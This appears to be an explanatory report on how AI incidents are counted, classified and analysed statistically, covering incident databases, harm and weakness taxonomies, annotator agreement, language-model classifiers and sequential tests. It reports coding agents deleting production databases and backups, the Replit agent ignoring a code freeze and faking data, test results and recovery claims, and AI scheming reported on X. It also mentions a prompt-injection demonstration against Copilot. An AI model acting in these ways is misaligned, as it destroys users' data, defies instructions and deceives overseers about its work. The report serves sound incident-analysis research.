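Suppose a developer updates its language model in March 2026, and the new version confuses milligrams with millilitres when parents ask about a children's painkiller. The pharmacy chain's chatbot and an advice app for new parents both use the model. Across both apps, 300 users complain, and 12 of them say a child became ill after taking the wrong dose. Two newspapers cover the story in the same week. Three weeks later, a third uses it to open a feature on dangerous health advice from chatbots.

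The companies have 300 reports, and an engineer would find one flaw in one model version. An editor at the AI Incident Database has three articles. If the editor treats the model as the system involved, the 12 illnesses can be one incident with 11 variants, though in practice the editor might well record them all under one incident number without listing the variants, since the articles describe them together. If the editor treats each app as a separate system, there are two related incidents. Security coordinators face a similar choice when a *universal flaw* affects several developers' products, and CVE has its own rules for counting vulnerabilities that products share.

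The OECD's software would probably group the first two articles and give the third its own entry. For SORT, the analyst could ask how many conversations about medicine doses in apps using this developer's models contain a wrong dose each calendar year. Suppose the companies' logs show 2,400 such conversations out of 4 million.

Now suppose that in 2025 only the pharmacy chatbot used the developer's model, and that one version of it had three unrelated dosing flaws. They led to 150 complaints and 20 illnesses, and each flaw received one newspaper article. The logs for that year show 1,000 wrong doses in 1 million conversations. Taking the model as the system and recording every illness as an incident or a variant, the comparison looks like this:

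| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | 150 | 300 | +100% |
| Newspaper articles | 3 | 3 | None |
| People made ill | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Flaws | 3 | 1 | −67% |
| Faulty model versions | 1 | 1 | None |
| AI Incident Database: incident numbers | 3 | 1 | −67% |
| AI Incident Database: incidents plus variants | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| OECD entries | 3 | 2 | −33% |
| SORT: conversations with a wrong dose | 1,000 | 2,400 | +140% |
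| SORT: wrong doses per 1,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.6 | −40% |

The developer could announce that flaws had fallen by two-thirds, a consumer group could reply that complaints had doubled, and both would be right. The last row is the most useful for a parent deciding whether to trust one answer. A hospital preparing for poisonings would care more about the number of people made ill, and neither the parent nor the hospital would learn much from the number of articles.

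### Cases that fit badly

Harm spread thinly over millions of people can count as one incident or as none. For example, a chatbot might overcharge customers by 50 cents on ten million purchases. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, this could count as an incident if a source identified the deployment and traceable transactions, but a study that showed only a statistical disparity would be an issue. Editors have sometimes been less strict. Paeth and colleagues discuss an entry about YouTube reportedly recommending election-fraud videos more often to people who already doubted the election result, although it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. In SORT, the unit can be a single purchase, but someone still has to obtain the sales records. Mengesha and colleagues accept that surveys and platform data are needed for harms too diffuse for individual reports.

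A failure that returns after a fix is also hard to classify. If engineers correct the painkiller fault in April and another update brings it back in September, an editor might call the second episode a variant. But the model has changed in between, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. The editor could also open a new incident because the failed repair is important in itself. The variant identifier does not include a model version or the date of a fix, so it does not show whether the fault came back or never went away.

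SORT would also miss the return if the timeframe were a calendar year, because both episodes fall in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of two periods cannot detect a rise and fall within one of them. A monthly count could detect this if there were enough data for each month.

Long conversations make it hard to say when an incident happened. Suppose a man begins confiding in a chatbot in October 2024, shows signs of delusion in December, goes to hospital in February 2025 and sues in 2026. Under the guide, editors use the date of the harmful event or, in an ongoing episode, the date when harm first occurred. They use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report only if they cannot establish an earlier one. This incident could therefore be dated to 2024, 2025 or 2026, depending on what the sources reveal.

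The Dutch childcare benefits scandal presents the same problem on a larger scale. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care.

Even a clear event can end up in the wrong year if the analyst uses the date of the report. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents. With that delay, a crash in August would appear in the following year's figures.

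### Merging and splitting records

Merging records saves work and prevents a well-publicised event from being counted many times, but it can also hide repeated failures in a single record. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. In a total of incidents, the Autopilot entry counts the same as a single crash in which nobody died.

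Splitting keeps each event visible, but it inflates the total when two records describe the same event. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that seemed to pursue unwanted goals, sometimes covertly. They reduced 895 reports to 698 incidents by merging matching reports within a 60-day window. Without that step, their total would have been 28% higher. They acknowledge that merging can both miss duplicates and combine separate incidents. A longer window would catch more late posts about an old event, but it would also be more likely to count a recurrence as part of the original event.

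Linked variants are meant to avoid this trade-off. Each event keeps its own identifier under a shared incident number. An analyst can then count incident numbers to see how many distinct problems there were, and count variants to see how often each recurred. In the dosage example, the count of incident numbers falls from 3 to 1, and the count of variants falls from 20 to 12.

Editors have to know which system was involved and what caused the failure, but news articles often include neither. Volume is also a problem. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, describes the database's first 6,173 reports as 6,173 debates and warns that the number of misuse cases is "approaching an infinity". Recording repeated cases as variants takes less work, but people still have to report each one and match it to the right incident.

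When editors are unsure whether reports describe one incident or several, keeping separate, linked records seems the better default. An analyst can combine linked records in seconds, but splitting a merged record means going back to the original sources, which may not distinguish the events. The links should also note the model version and the date of any attempted fix, because without them analysts can't tell whether the fix worked, even from a complete list of variants.

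## How flaws and incidents are classified

Linked variants show an analyst that one product keeps failing in the same way. To find out whether different products fail in similar ways, the analyst needs labels that unrelated records can share. These labels come from a *taxonomy*, a fixed set of categories for counting and comparing flaws or incidents.

A case can have several correct labels at once, and which one to use depends on what the analyst wants to know. For the child who went to hospital because a chatbot recommended too much fever syrup, a health ministry might choose physical harm. An engineer might choose unreliable source text, and a security team might choose data poisoning if an attacker had planted the dose in a customer review.

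Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incident taxonomies describe either why a failure happened or what harm it did. Security specialists also use lists of weaknesses, such as CWE for ordinary software. A weakness category describes something that could fail again, whether or not it has hurt anyone, so it can cover flaws as well as incidents.

### Why harm labels rarely point to a remedy

*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compares the fields of three public databases of AI incidents. It distinguishes *phenotypical* categories, which describe what an observer can see, from *genotypical* ones, which describe the underlying factors. The databases mostly recorded the location and sector of each incident, and lacked critical information about the causes of harm, its impacts and the responses to it.

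"Physical harm to a child" is a phenotypical label. It would also fit the pharmacy case if the chatbot had copied a customer review, confused milligrams with millilitres, or given the right dose so unclearly that a parent misread it. The chain would have to stop the chatbot from using reviews in the first case, get the model corrected in the second, and rewrite the display in the third. A regulator with forty records labelled "physical harm" could learn that medicine chatbots deserve attention, but not what anyone should change.

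Turri and Dzombak want databases to keep observable features and add more of them, because analysts have to work out the underlying factors from what someone observed and wrote down. They take as their example the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds over a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. For AI, they suggest recording a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and any retraining or changes to the data over time.

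They also warn that aviation may be an imperfect guide. Aviation problems typically come from a faulty part that many aircraft share, whereas AI failures up to 2022 tended to be specific to one system and its context. AI failures are probably less specific now that so many products rely on a few general-purpose models, which makes labels for underlying causes more useful than they were.

### Taxonomies of causes and harms

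The *Goals, Methods and Failures* taxonomy (GMF) is the most technical scheme that the AI Incident Database hosts. Annotators record what the system was for (such as face recognition), what method it used (such as a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models) and what went wrong technically (such as biased or insufficient training data).

News articles seldom establish a technical cause, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". They also record their reasons for choosing the label and save the passage that supports it. Analysts can count only the known causes or include the potential ones. If an investigation later confirms a suspected cause, an editor can change "potential" to "known".

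However, GMF has a large gap. Paeth and colleagues note that it covers only technical failures, while the database also includes harm from systems that worked as intended. Software that makes a convincing deepfake, for example, has worked as intended. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Many of those incidents probably involve no technical failure to label.

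The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built its framework around harm. The framework requires four elements: someone or something that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators then distinguish *tangible* from *intangible* harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that is only possible. Tangible harm involves observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms.

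Under these definitions, the child's overdose is tangible harm that occurred. If the chatbot gave the same wrong dose and nobody acted on it, the harm would be tangible but only possible. If it revealed one customer's prescriptions to another, the loss of privacy would be intangible harm that occurred. CSET's annotators also record any characteristic, such as age or race, by which harm fell unevenly. This field is directly relevant to one kind of systemic problem, in which a system harms one subgroup more than others. However, annotators can fill it in only if the source mentions the unevenness.

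Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took a different route and compiled risks that other people had described. By the count in Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, they have now collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They sort these in two ways. The *causal taxonomy* has three labels:

- *Entity*: whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the risk.
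- *Intent*: whether the outcome was intentional.
- *Timing*: whether it arose before or after deployment.

The *domain taxonomy* has 24 subdomains within seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

These "causal" labels give limited information about what caused an incident. "AI, unintentional, after deployment" describes the wrong dose, a robotaxi crash and a mistranslated court document, which have little in common that an engineer could fix. The timing label barely distinguishes incidents in a database, because people mostly report failures of products already in use. On one page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents count as pre-deployment. The intent label is more informative,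 since it splits the same incidents almost in half.

AIAAIC's harm taxonomy is finer, with 9 main categories and 69 subcategories. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as an extension of the labels AIAAIC already used for sectors, technologies, purposes and impacts. Fine categories make it easier to find similar cases but harder to count them. AIAAIC has a little over 2,200 entries, so even if they were spread evenly, each subcategory would hold only about 32.

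### Taxonomies of weaknesses

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts weaknesses into three domains: security, ethics and performance. Security includes data poisoning and model theft, ethics includes bias and misinformation, and performance includes privacy, physical safety and data that drift from what the model learned. A second label gives the development stage at which the risk arises, from understanding the business problem to deployment. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reproduce the full scheme in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

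One AVID report describes a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. AVID files the report under ethics, with the subcategories bias and group fairness, and under the deployment stage. These labels would help a developer find other biased models before using one, and AVID can apply them to a flaw even when there is no victim or news story.

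OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, publishes one list for applications that use large language models (LLMs) and another for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Each column below is a separate list, so entries in the same row do not correspond.

| LLM applications (August 2026) | AI agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|
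| Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
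| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Lambros and Wilson (2026) explain in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that the LLM list's ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a survey of about 29 practitioners and one quarter to incident data. That weighting suits a list meant to warn people about new threats, but an analyst should use the categories without treating the order as a measure of how often each weakness causes incidents.

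### The Agent Incident Registry

Neither the harm frameworks nor the OWASP lists record how an agent came to do damage. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, set out to fill this gap with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a source that the curators have retrieved and a verbatim quotation that supports it. The main fields are:

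- *Causal role*: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or someone only drew a response out of it.
- *Disclosure class*: an attack in the wild, a vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly, a research demonstration, or a safety failure with no attacker.
- *Realised harm*: whether a real party suffered a consequence.
- *Autonomy*: assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, judged by what the agent did and not by how the company markets it.
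- *Mechanism*: which of 12 kinds of system was involved, which of eight pathways triggered the event, and what safeguards existed.

Separating harm from disclosure class prevents the common error of recording a demonstrated exploit as a harmful incident. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The title of a paper about the flaw calls it a real-world exploit, but the registry records it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

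Curators enter "unknown" in a mandatory field when the source lacks the information. Safeguard performance is "unknown" in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all of them. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how events are selected and labeled for the registry.

### One deleted database under six schemes

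In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly produced fake data and test results, and wrongly stated that nobody could restore the database.

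Four of the schemes below have published labels for this event. A language model assigned the MIT labels, which appear in the database's entry for the event. The second row comes from the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), and the OWASP label comes from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The database entry has no CSET or GMF labels, so the labels in the last two rows are this report's own, based on those schemes' definitions and the public account.

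| Scheme | Labels | A question the labels help answer | A question they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | AI; unintentional; post-deployment; lack of capability or robustness | Are more recorded incidents accidental or deliberate? | What should the developer change? |
| OECD | Economic or property harm; reputational harm; business affected; IT infrastructure and digital security | Which industries appear most often in the news? | Did the cases have a common cause? |
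| OWASP agent list | Rogue agents | Which other agents acted outside their instructions? | How much damage did they do? |
| Agent Incident Registry | Semi-autonomous; realised harm | How often did agents do recorded damage without approval for each command? | Would an approval step have prevented it? |
| CSET | Tangible harm that occurred | How many recorded incidents caused observable loss? | Why did the loss happen? |
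| GMF | Known goal: software development; known method: language model; technical failure: potential at most | Which kinds of system recur in failures? | Which technical fault should engineers look for? |

The third column has no question about how often Replit's agent fails, because no label gives the number of tasks it completed safely.

Similar deletions followed. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration and wiped an online learning site's production systems and backups. The next month, another coding agent deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, within nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

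An analyst looking for these cases could search the MIT labels for unintentional failures caused by a lack of capability, but the results would also include the wrong dose of fever syrup. The registry's fields narrow the search much more, to coding agents that did real damage with no attacker involved. In both 2026 cases, the agent could reach the backups. This is the most practical common feature because a company can act on it immediately by keeping backups where no agent has permission to delete them. It appears in the written descriptions but not in any of the labels above.

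Automatically searching incident descriptions can't easily replace classifying the incidents. The database's entry on Replit lists incidents with similar text, including one in which a security robot fell into a fountain and another in which YouTube banned a chess channel by mistake. A human editor added the useful link, to an incident in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files.

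### How much of each database has labels

People have labelled only a small part of the AI Incident Database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels out of more than 750, or at most 29% and 25%. Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that the taxonomy fields were still optional and inconsistently filled, and that most records had only basic details such as the date, the system and the parties involved.

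*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used a language model to apply the MIT taxonomies to every incident in the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository has continued this work and adds a severity score for each type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies across the full database, but this is true only of human annotators.

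Partial labelling matters most when the labelled incidents differ from the rest. For example, if annotators labelled the oldest incidents first, a chart of CSET labels would include few incidents involving chatbots and agents. An analyst can avoid this by labelling a random sample. A few hundred random incidents would be more useful than twice as many chosen for convenience.

Other collections are more complete but smaller. The Agent Incident Registry has labels for all 487 records. AVID's website showed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports when Krawczyk and colleagues examined it, too few for most comparisons between its categories.

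### Agreement between annotators

If two trained people give the same incident different labels, a count of those labels partly measures who did the labelling. Researchers usually report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot when one category is much more common than the others. With the MIT timing label, two annotators who each picked "post-deployment" at random 98% of the time would agree on about 96% of incidents but have a kappa of zero.

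At CSET, two annotators independently classify every incident, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and questions reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm is especially hard to classify because an annotator often cannot tell whether it happened or only could have happened.

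In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently classified 20 incidents and agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1.00. With so few incidents, though, two people whose true disagreement rate was about 14% would still agree on all of them roughly 5% of the time.

Annotators can also agree on a class that isn't useful. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both annotators classified them as legal liability, although hallucination was also an available class. An engineer who searched this collection for hallucinations would miss both cases. A scheme that mixes causes with consequences in a single list will keep producing this problem, however well people apply it.

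Kumar and colleagues do not report a kappa for the Agent Incident Registry. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check could catch errors but not measure independent agreement. They flag 113 records, 23% of the total, where it is debatable whether the agent, a person or an attacker played the causal role. That is a large share for one of the registry's central fields, so an analyst should count agent actions both with and without those records.

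### Language models as classifiers

Software assigns most of the labels in the largest collections, including all of the OECD's. Lambros and Wilson provide the most detailed recent evidence on how well this works. They gathered 7,714 incidents, mostly from security databases, had three language models sort them into 20 categories that OWASP was considering for its 2026 list, and compared the results with human judgements.

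The main measure was *precision*, the share of incidents with a given label that belong there. It was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain weaknesses. It was only 31% for hidden context exposure, in which a system reveals instructions or data meant to stay out of sight, and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical representations a system uses to search text.

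These differences reflect how clearly the definitions separate the categories. Attackers often expose hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents involve both. Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 incidents that another OWASP team had collected and labelled, and matched only 26% of that team's labels.

An analyst who knows the error rates can still correct a total. Besides precision, this requires *recall*, the share of the incidents that truly belong to a category which the classifier finds:

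estimated true number = number labelled × precision / recall

If the classifier labels 100 incidents as vector weaknesses with a precision of 13%, about 13 are genuine. If it finds half of all genuine cases, the true number is about 26. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction that carries the uncertainty through to the result. In a separate check against 1,200 human-labelled incidents, the ranking of categories by frequency was close to the true ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.918.

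The correction doesn't identify the 13 genuine cases, so it doesn't help someone who wants to read them. It also misstates trends if precision changes. For example, if reporters started describing these attacks more clearly, precision might double to 26% while recall stayed the same. If there were still 100 labels a year, the number of genuine cases would have doubled with no change in the number of labels.

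The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better wherever the definitions are clear. But the figures may be too high for other kinds of reports, because Lambros and Wilson measured precision only on security records, which read like engineering notes. They did not measure it on the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, whose summaries read like journalism and are closer to what the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor contain.

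Classifiers also need an option to assign no category, and need to use it when none fits. About 38% of the human-labelled incidents fitted none of the categories, yet the baseline classifier in that check assigned a category to every one of them. One of the language models in the comparison marked 49% of them as out of scope. A classifier without this option labels biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors as weaknesses in language models.

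High agreement between a model and people can also result from testing the model on the same examples used to refine its prompt. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to rate which work tasks had been exposed to AI in each incident. The model's kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76 at first, below the 0.89 between the two researchers. After they refined the prompt, it rose to 0.97 on the same 100 incidents. Testing on new incidents would have been fairer and would probably have produced a lower score.

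Errors can enter before classification begins. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* classifies how companies and authorities respond to incidents, using responses that a language model extracted from news articles. A second model checked 375 of the extracted statements and judged 86.7% faithful to the article. Most of the others left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, so an allegation could be recorded as fact. Mistakes were concentrated in non-English articles, which could distort comparisons between countries.

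For now, automatic labels seem good enough to find candidate cases and to compare broad, well-defined categories. Before relying on a narrow category or a trend, an analyst should check by hand a random sample from each period and type of source being compared.

### One shared taxonomy or several

The AI Incident Database decided early on to host several taxonomies. Its announcement, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, argued that reasonable people will have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues agree, and contrast taxonomies with legal definitions, which cause friction when they conflict because they determine who has to report what. Conflicting taxonomies often just serve different purposes, as the six sets of labels for the Replit case do.

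One argument for a single taxonomy is that it would make databases easier to compare. At present, someone must decide which categories match before adding AIAAIC's harm totals to CSET's. Another argument is that each extra scheme makes more work for annotators, who have not finished applying the existing ones. Translating between schemes is also laborious because most AI risk taxonomies, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, exist only as text in research papers. They single out AVID for publishing its scheme in a structured format that software can read.

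A *crosswalk*, a set of rules for translating one scheme into another, has some of the benefits of both schemes. Kumar and colleagues mapped their registry to OWASP's agent list. They found at least one matching category for 451 records and marked the other 36, mostly failures of physical systems such as vehicles, as outside the list's scope. But 175 of the mapped records got their OWASP labels from rules alone, so those labels are only as reliable as the fields they were derived from.

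It would be sensible to standardise the facts and leave the interpretation open. Every record could state which system and version was involved, what happened and when, who was affected, what the system had permission to do, and which source supports each point. Different groups could then apply their own taxonomies to the same facts. Language models strengthen the case for this approach because they can relabel a whole database with little effort when a better scheme comes along, but they cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public data leave out sensitive but useful material such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) or its browser history.

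### Overlapping categories and changing technology

Incidents often fit more than one category. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. It fits three categories that were candidates for the OWASP list: misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI, and attacks through images or sound. Assigning each incident to a single category is convenient because each incident counts once and the shares add up to 100%, but it overcounts the categories that classifiers favour and undercounts the others.

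The Replit deletion has the same problem. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file it under rogue agents. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, it could also be tool misuse if the agent had permission to delete the database, because that category covers unsafe use of a legitimate tool within an agent's permissions. The incident's page lists only one MIT subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, which doesn't cover the fake data.

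Letting a record have several labels avoids forcing a choice between them but complicates counting. The registry's 451 in-scope records have 964 OWASP labels, and 350 records have more than one, so an analyst has to say whether a percentage refers to records or labels. Kumar and colleagues also mark one label per record as primary, which is a good compromise. An analyst can count only the primary labels when the shares need to add up to 100%, and all the labels when looking for related cases.

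Written rules for borderline cases also help, if the labeller has them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* sets out several, such as treating a government fine as a legal action rather than a financial one. The people who built the taxonomy used these rules, but the prompt for the language model that applied it did not include them.

That project also shows that categories drawn from the literature can miss some of the most common responses to incidents. It started with an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, based on 13 existing frameworks, and had to add four categories for things that organisations and authorities do in practice, including lawsuits, compensation and denial. Depending on the database, between 77% and 81% of the classified records had at least one label from these additions.

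Categories also need revision as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer era would now put most incidents under "other". Frequent revision keeps the categories relevant but breaks comparisons between years. For its 2026 list, OWASP considered ten existing categories, six new ones that it kept off the list for now, and four narrower ones that it folded into existing categories. If a later edition adds one of the six, incidents may move into it from older categories even if systems still fail in the same ways.

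Broad categories last longer, but they can be too broad to be useful, as the MIT timing label shows. It is better to store the taxonomy version with each label and apply both the old and new versions to at least one year of incidents. If "other" makes up 30% of that year's incidents under the old version and 10% under the new one, an analyst knows to expect a break of that size in the trend. Kumar and colleagues make such revisions easier by giving each record a permanent identifier that does not depend on its labels, so anyone who cited the Replit case as AIR-2025-0061 can still find it after the categories change.

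## Inferring rates of harm from who reports

A database of reports leaves out everyone whom a system served without harm and everyone it harmed who didn't report it. Without those numbers, an analyst cannot calculate a rate of harm, however carefully people count and label the reports. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count depends on how often each use causes harm, how much people use the system, and how likely they are to report harm. If reports double, any of these could be the reason.

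Official records occasionally supply the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and to report their total miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues used the mileage to adjust counts of autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents barely changed. The number per million miles appeared to fall, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

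Most AI products have no public measure of use comparable to miles driven, but an analyst can estimate whether harm falls unevenly on different groups without one. The method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht) requires only each group's share of the people who could have reported, and an assumption about how much groups differ in their tendency to report.

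### From shares of reports to relative risk

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has 100,000 users, and 10,000 of them use it in Spanish. The full truth about one year looks like this:

| | Spanish speakers | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Users harmed | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Harmed per 1,000 users | 16 | 9.3 | 10 |
| Reports per harmed user | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

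The database contains only the row of reports. The company's logs could supply the row of users, but nobody has the other three. The method uses four quantities:

- The *reference population* is everyone whom the system could have affected and who could therefore have reported. Here it is the 100,000 users, and the Spanish speakers' share of it, μ⁰, is 10%.
- The group's share of the reports, μ, is 20%.
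- The *report-to-incidence ratio* is the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person is harmed. It is 0.63 for Spanish speakers and 0.50 for all users, so Spanish speakers' ratio is 1.25 times the average.
- The *relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population, or 1.6.

Bayes' rule connects the group's share of reports to its share of the population:

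μ = P(report | group) × μ⁰ / P(report)

Dividing both sides by μ⁰ gives:

μ / μ⁰ = P(report | group) / P(report)

By definition, the probability of a report is the report-to-incidence ratio times the probability of harm. Substituting this above and below the line gives:

μ / μ⁰ = (group's ratio / average ratio) × relative risk

In the example, 2 = 1.25 × 1.6. The analyst can observe the 2 but has to make an assumption about the 1.25. If μ is at least β times μ⁰, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then:

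relative risk ≥ β / b

If 10% of users send 20% of reports and an analyst is confident that b is at most 1.25, the analyst can conclude that the relative risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. If b could be as high as 2, the bound falls to 1, and the reports no longer show that the group is at higher risk. The same 500 reports could then come from a chatbot that harmed 1% of users in each language, if all 100 harmed Spanish speakers reported but only 400 of the 900 other harmed users did.

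Underreporting doesn't distort this calculation if harmed users in every group report at the same rate. If only one in 100 did, μ / μ⁰ would still equal the relative risk, but the analyst would have to wait longer for enough reports. Mistaken reports from people who suffered no harm also cancel out, unless one group sends relatively more of them.

However, the method cannot detect harm that affects all groups equally. If an update made the chatbot three times as dangerous in both languages, each group's share of reports would stay the same. The method is also less sensitive to harm in large groups, because their relative risk cannot get very high. If a group with 60% of the users suffered all of the harm, its relative risk would be only 1 / 0.6 = 1.67.

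The choice of reference population can also change the answer. If Spanish speakers ask about doses twice as often as other users, a larger share of them will receive a wrong dose even when the chatbot is equally accurate for both groups. An engineer comparing the quality of answers should therefore use dose questions as the reference population, while a regulator who wants to know which customers are harmed more often should use customers.

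### Testing as the reports arrive

When there are few reports, a group's share of them can be high by luck. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use a *sequential test*, which checks after each report whether a group's excess is too large to be luck. It works as follows:

1. Before the reports arrive, the analyst lists the groups and finds each one's share of the reference population. The analyst also chooses β and α, the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.
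2. Each group gets its own hypothesis, that its share of reports is no more than β × μ⁰. With β = 1.25, the limit for Spanish speakers is 12.5%.
3. Every new report updates a running score for each group.
4. If a group's score passes its threshold, the test rejects that group's hypothesis and flags the group. Otherwise the analyst waits for the next report.

The analyst can choose β by multiplying the lowest relative risk worth an alarm by the largest plausible b. For example, an analyst who wants to know about any excess risk and thinks b is at most 1.25 could set β to 1.25.

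The threshold has to allow for repeated looks at the data, because an ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the analyst looks ten times at evenly spaced points, a two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. That chance rises to about 37% with 100 looks and approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

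It also has to account for testing many groups. With 29 independent groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 95%. The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides α by the number of groups, so each of the 29 gets an error rate of about 0.34%.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues compare two ways of keeping score. The *count-based* test counts the reports from a group. After t reports, with k groups, its threshold is:

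t × βμ⁰ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

The term before the plus sign is the number of reports to expect from a group exactly at the limit. The rest allows for chance, with log₂ t accounting for checking the data repeatedly and k for testing many groups. If C is ½, the guarantee holds for any number of reports. Using √(βμ⁰(1 − βμ⁰)) instead lowers the threshold, but the guarantee is then only approximate and needs many reports to be reliable.

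With a limit of 12.5%, 29 groups and α = 0.1, the strict version flags Spanish speakers if they send 36 of the first 100 reports or 200 of the first 1,000. If they steadily send 20% of reports, the strict version flags them after about 980 reports and the approximate version after about 420.

The *betting-style* test treats the reports as a gambling game. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each report that it will come from a Spanish speaker, at odds that would be fair if they sent exactly 12.5% of reports. The score is the logarithm of the gambler's money, and each report changes it like this:

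new score = old score + ln(1 + λ × (x − βμ⁰))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a report from a Spanish speaker multiplies the gambler's money by 1.44, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.94. If Spanish speakers send 12.5% of reports or fewer, the gambler can't expect to make money.

The test flags the group when the score reaches ln(k / α). For 29 groups and α = 0.1, this is ln(290), or about 5.7, which corresponds to the gambler turning $1 into $290. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of ever doing this in a fair or losing game is at most 1 in 290. The chance of any false alarm across the 29 groups is therefore at most 10%.

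If Spanish speakers send 20% of reports, a gambler who always uses λ = 0.5 reaches $290 after about 270 reports. That λ happens to suit this example, but the real algorithm starts with λ at zero and adjusts it after each report. It usually needs more reports, but it works even when we don't know the true share in advance.

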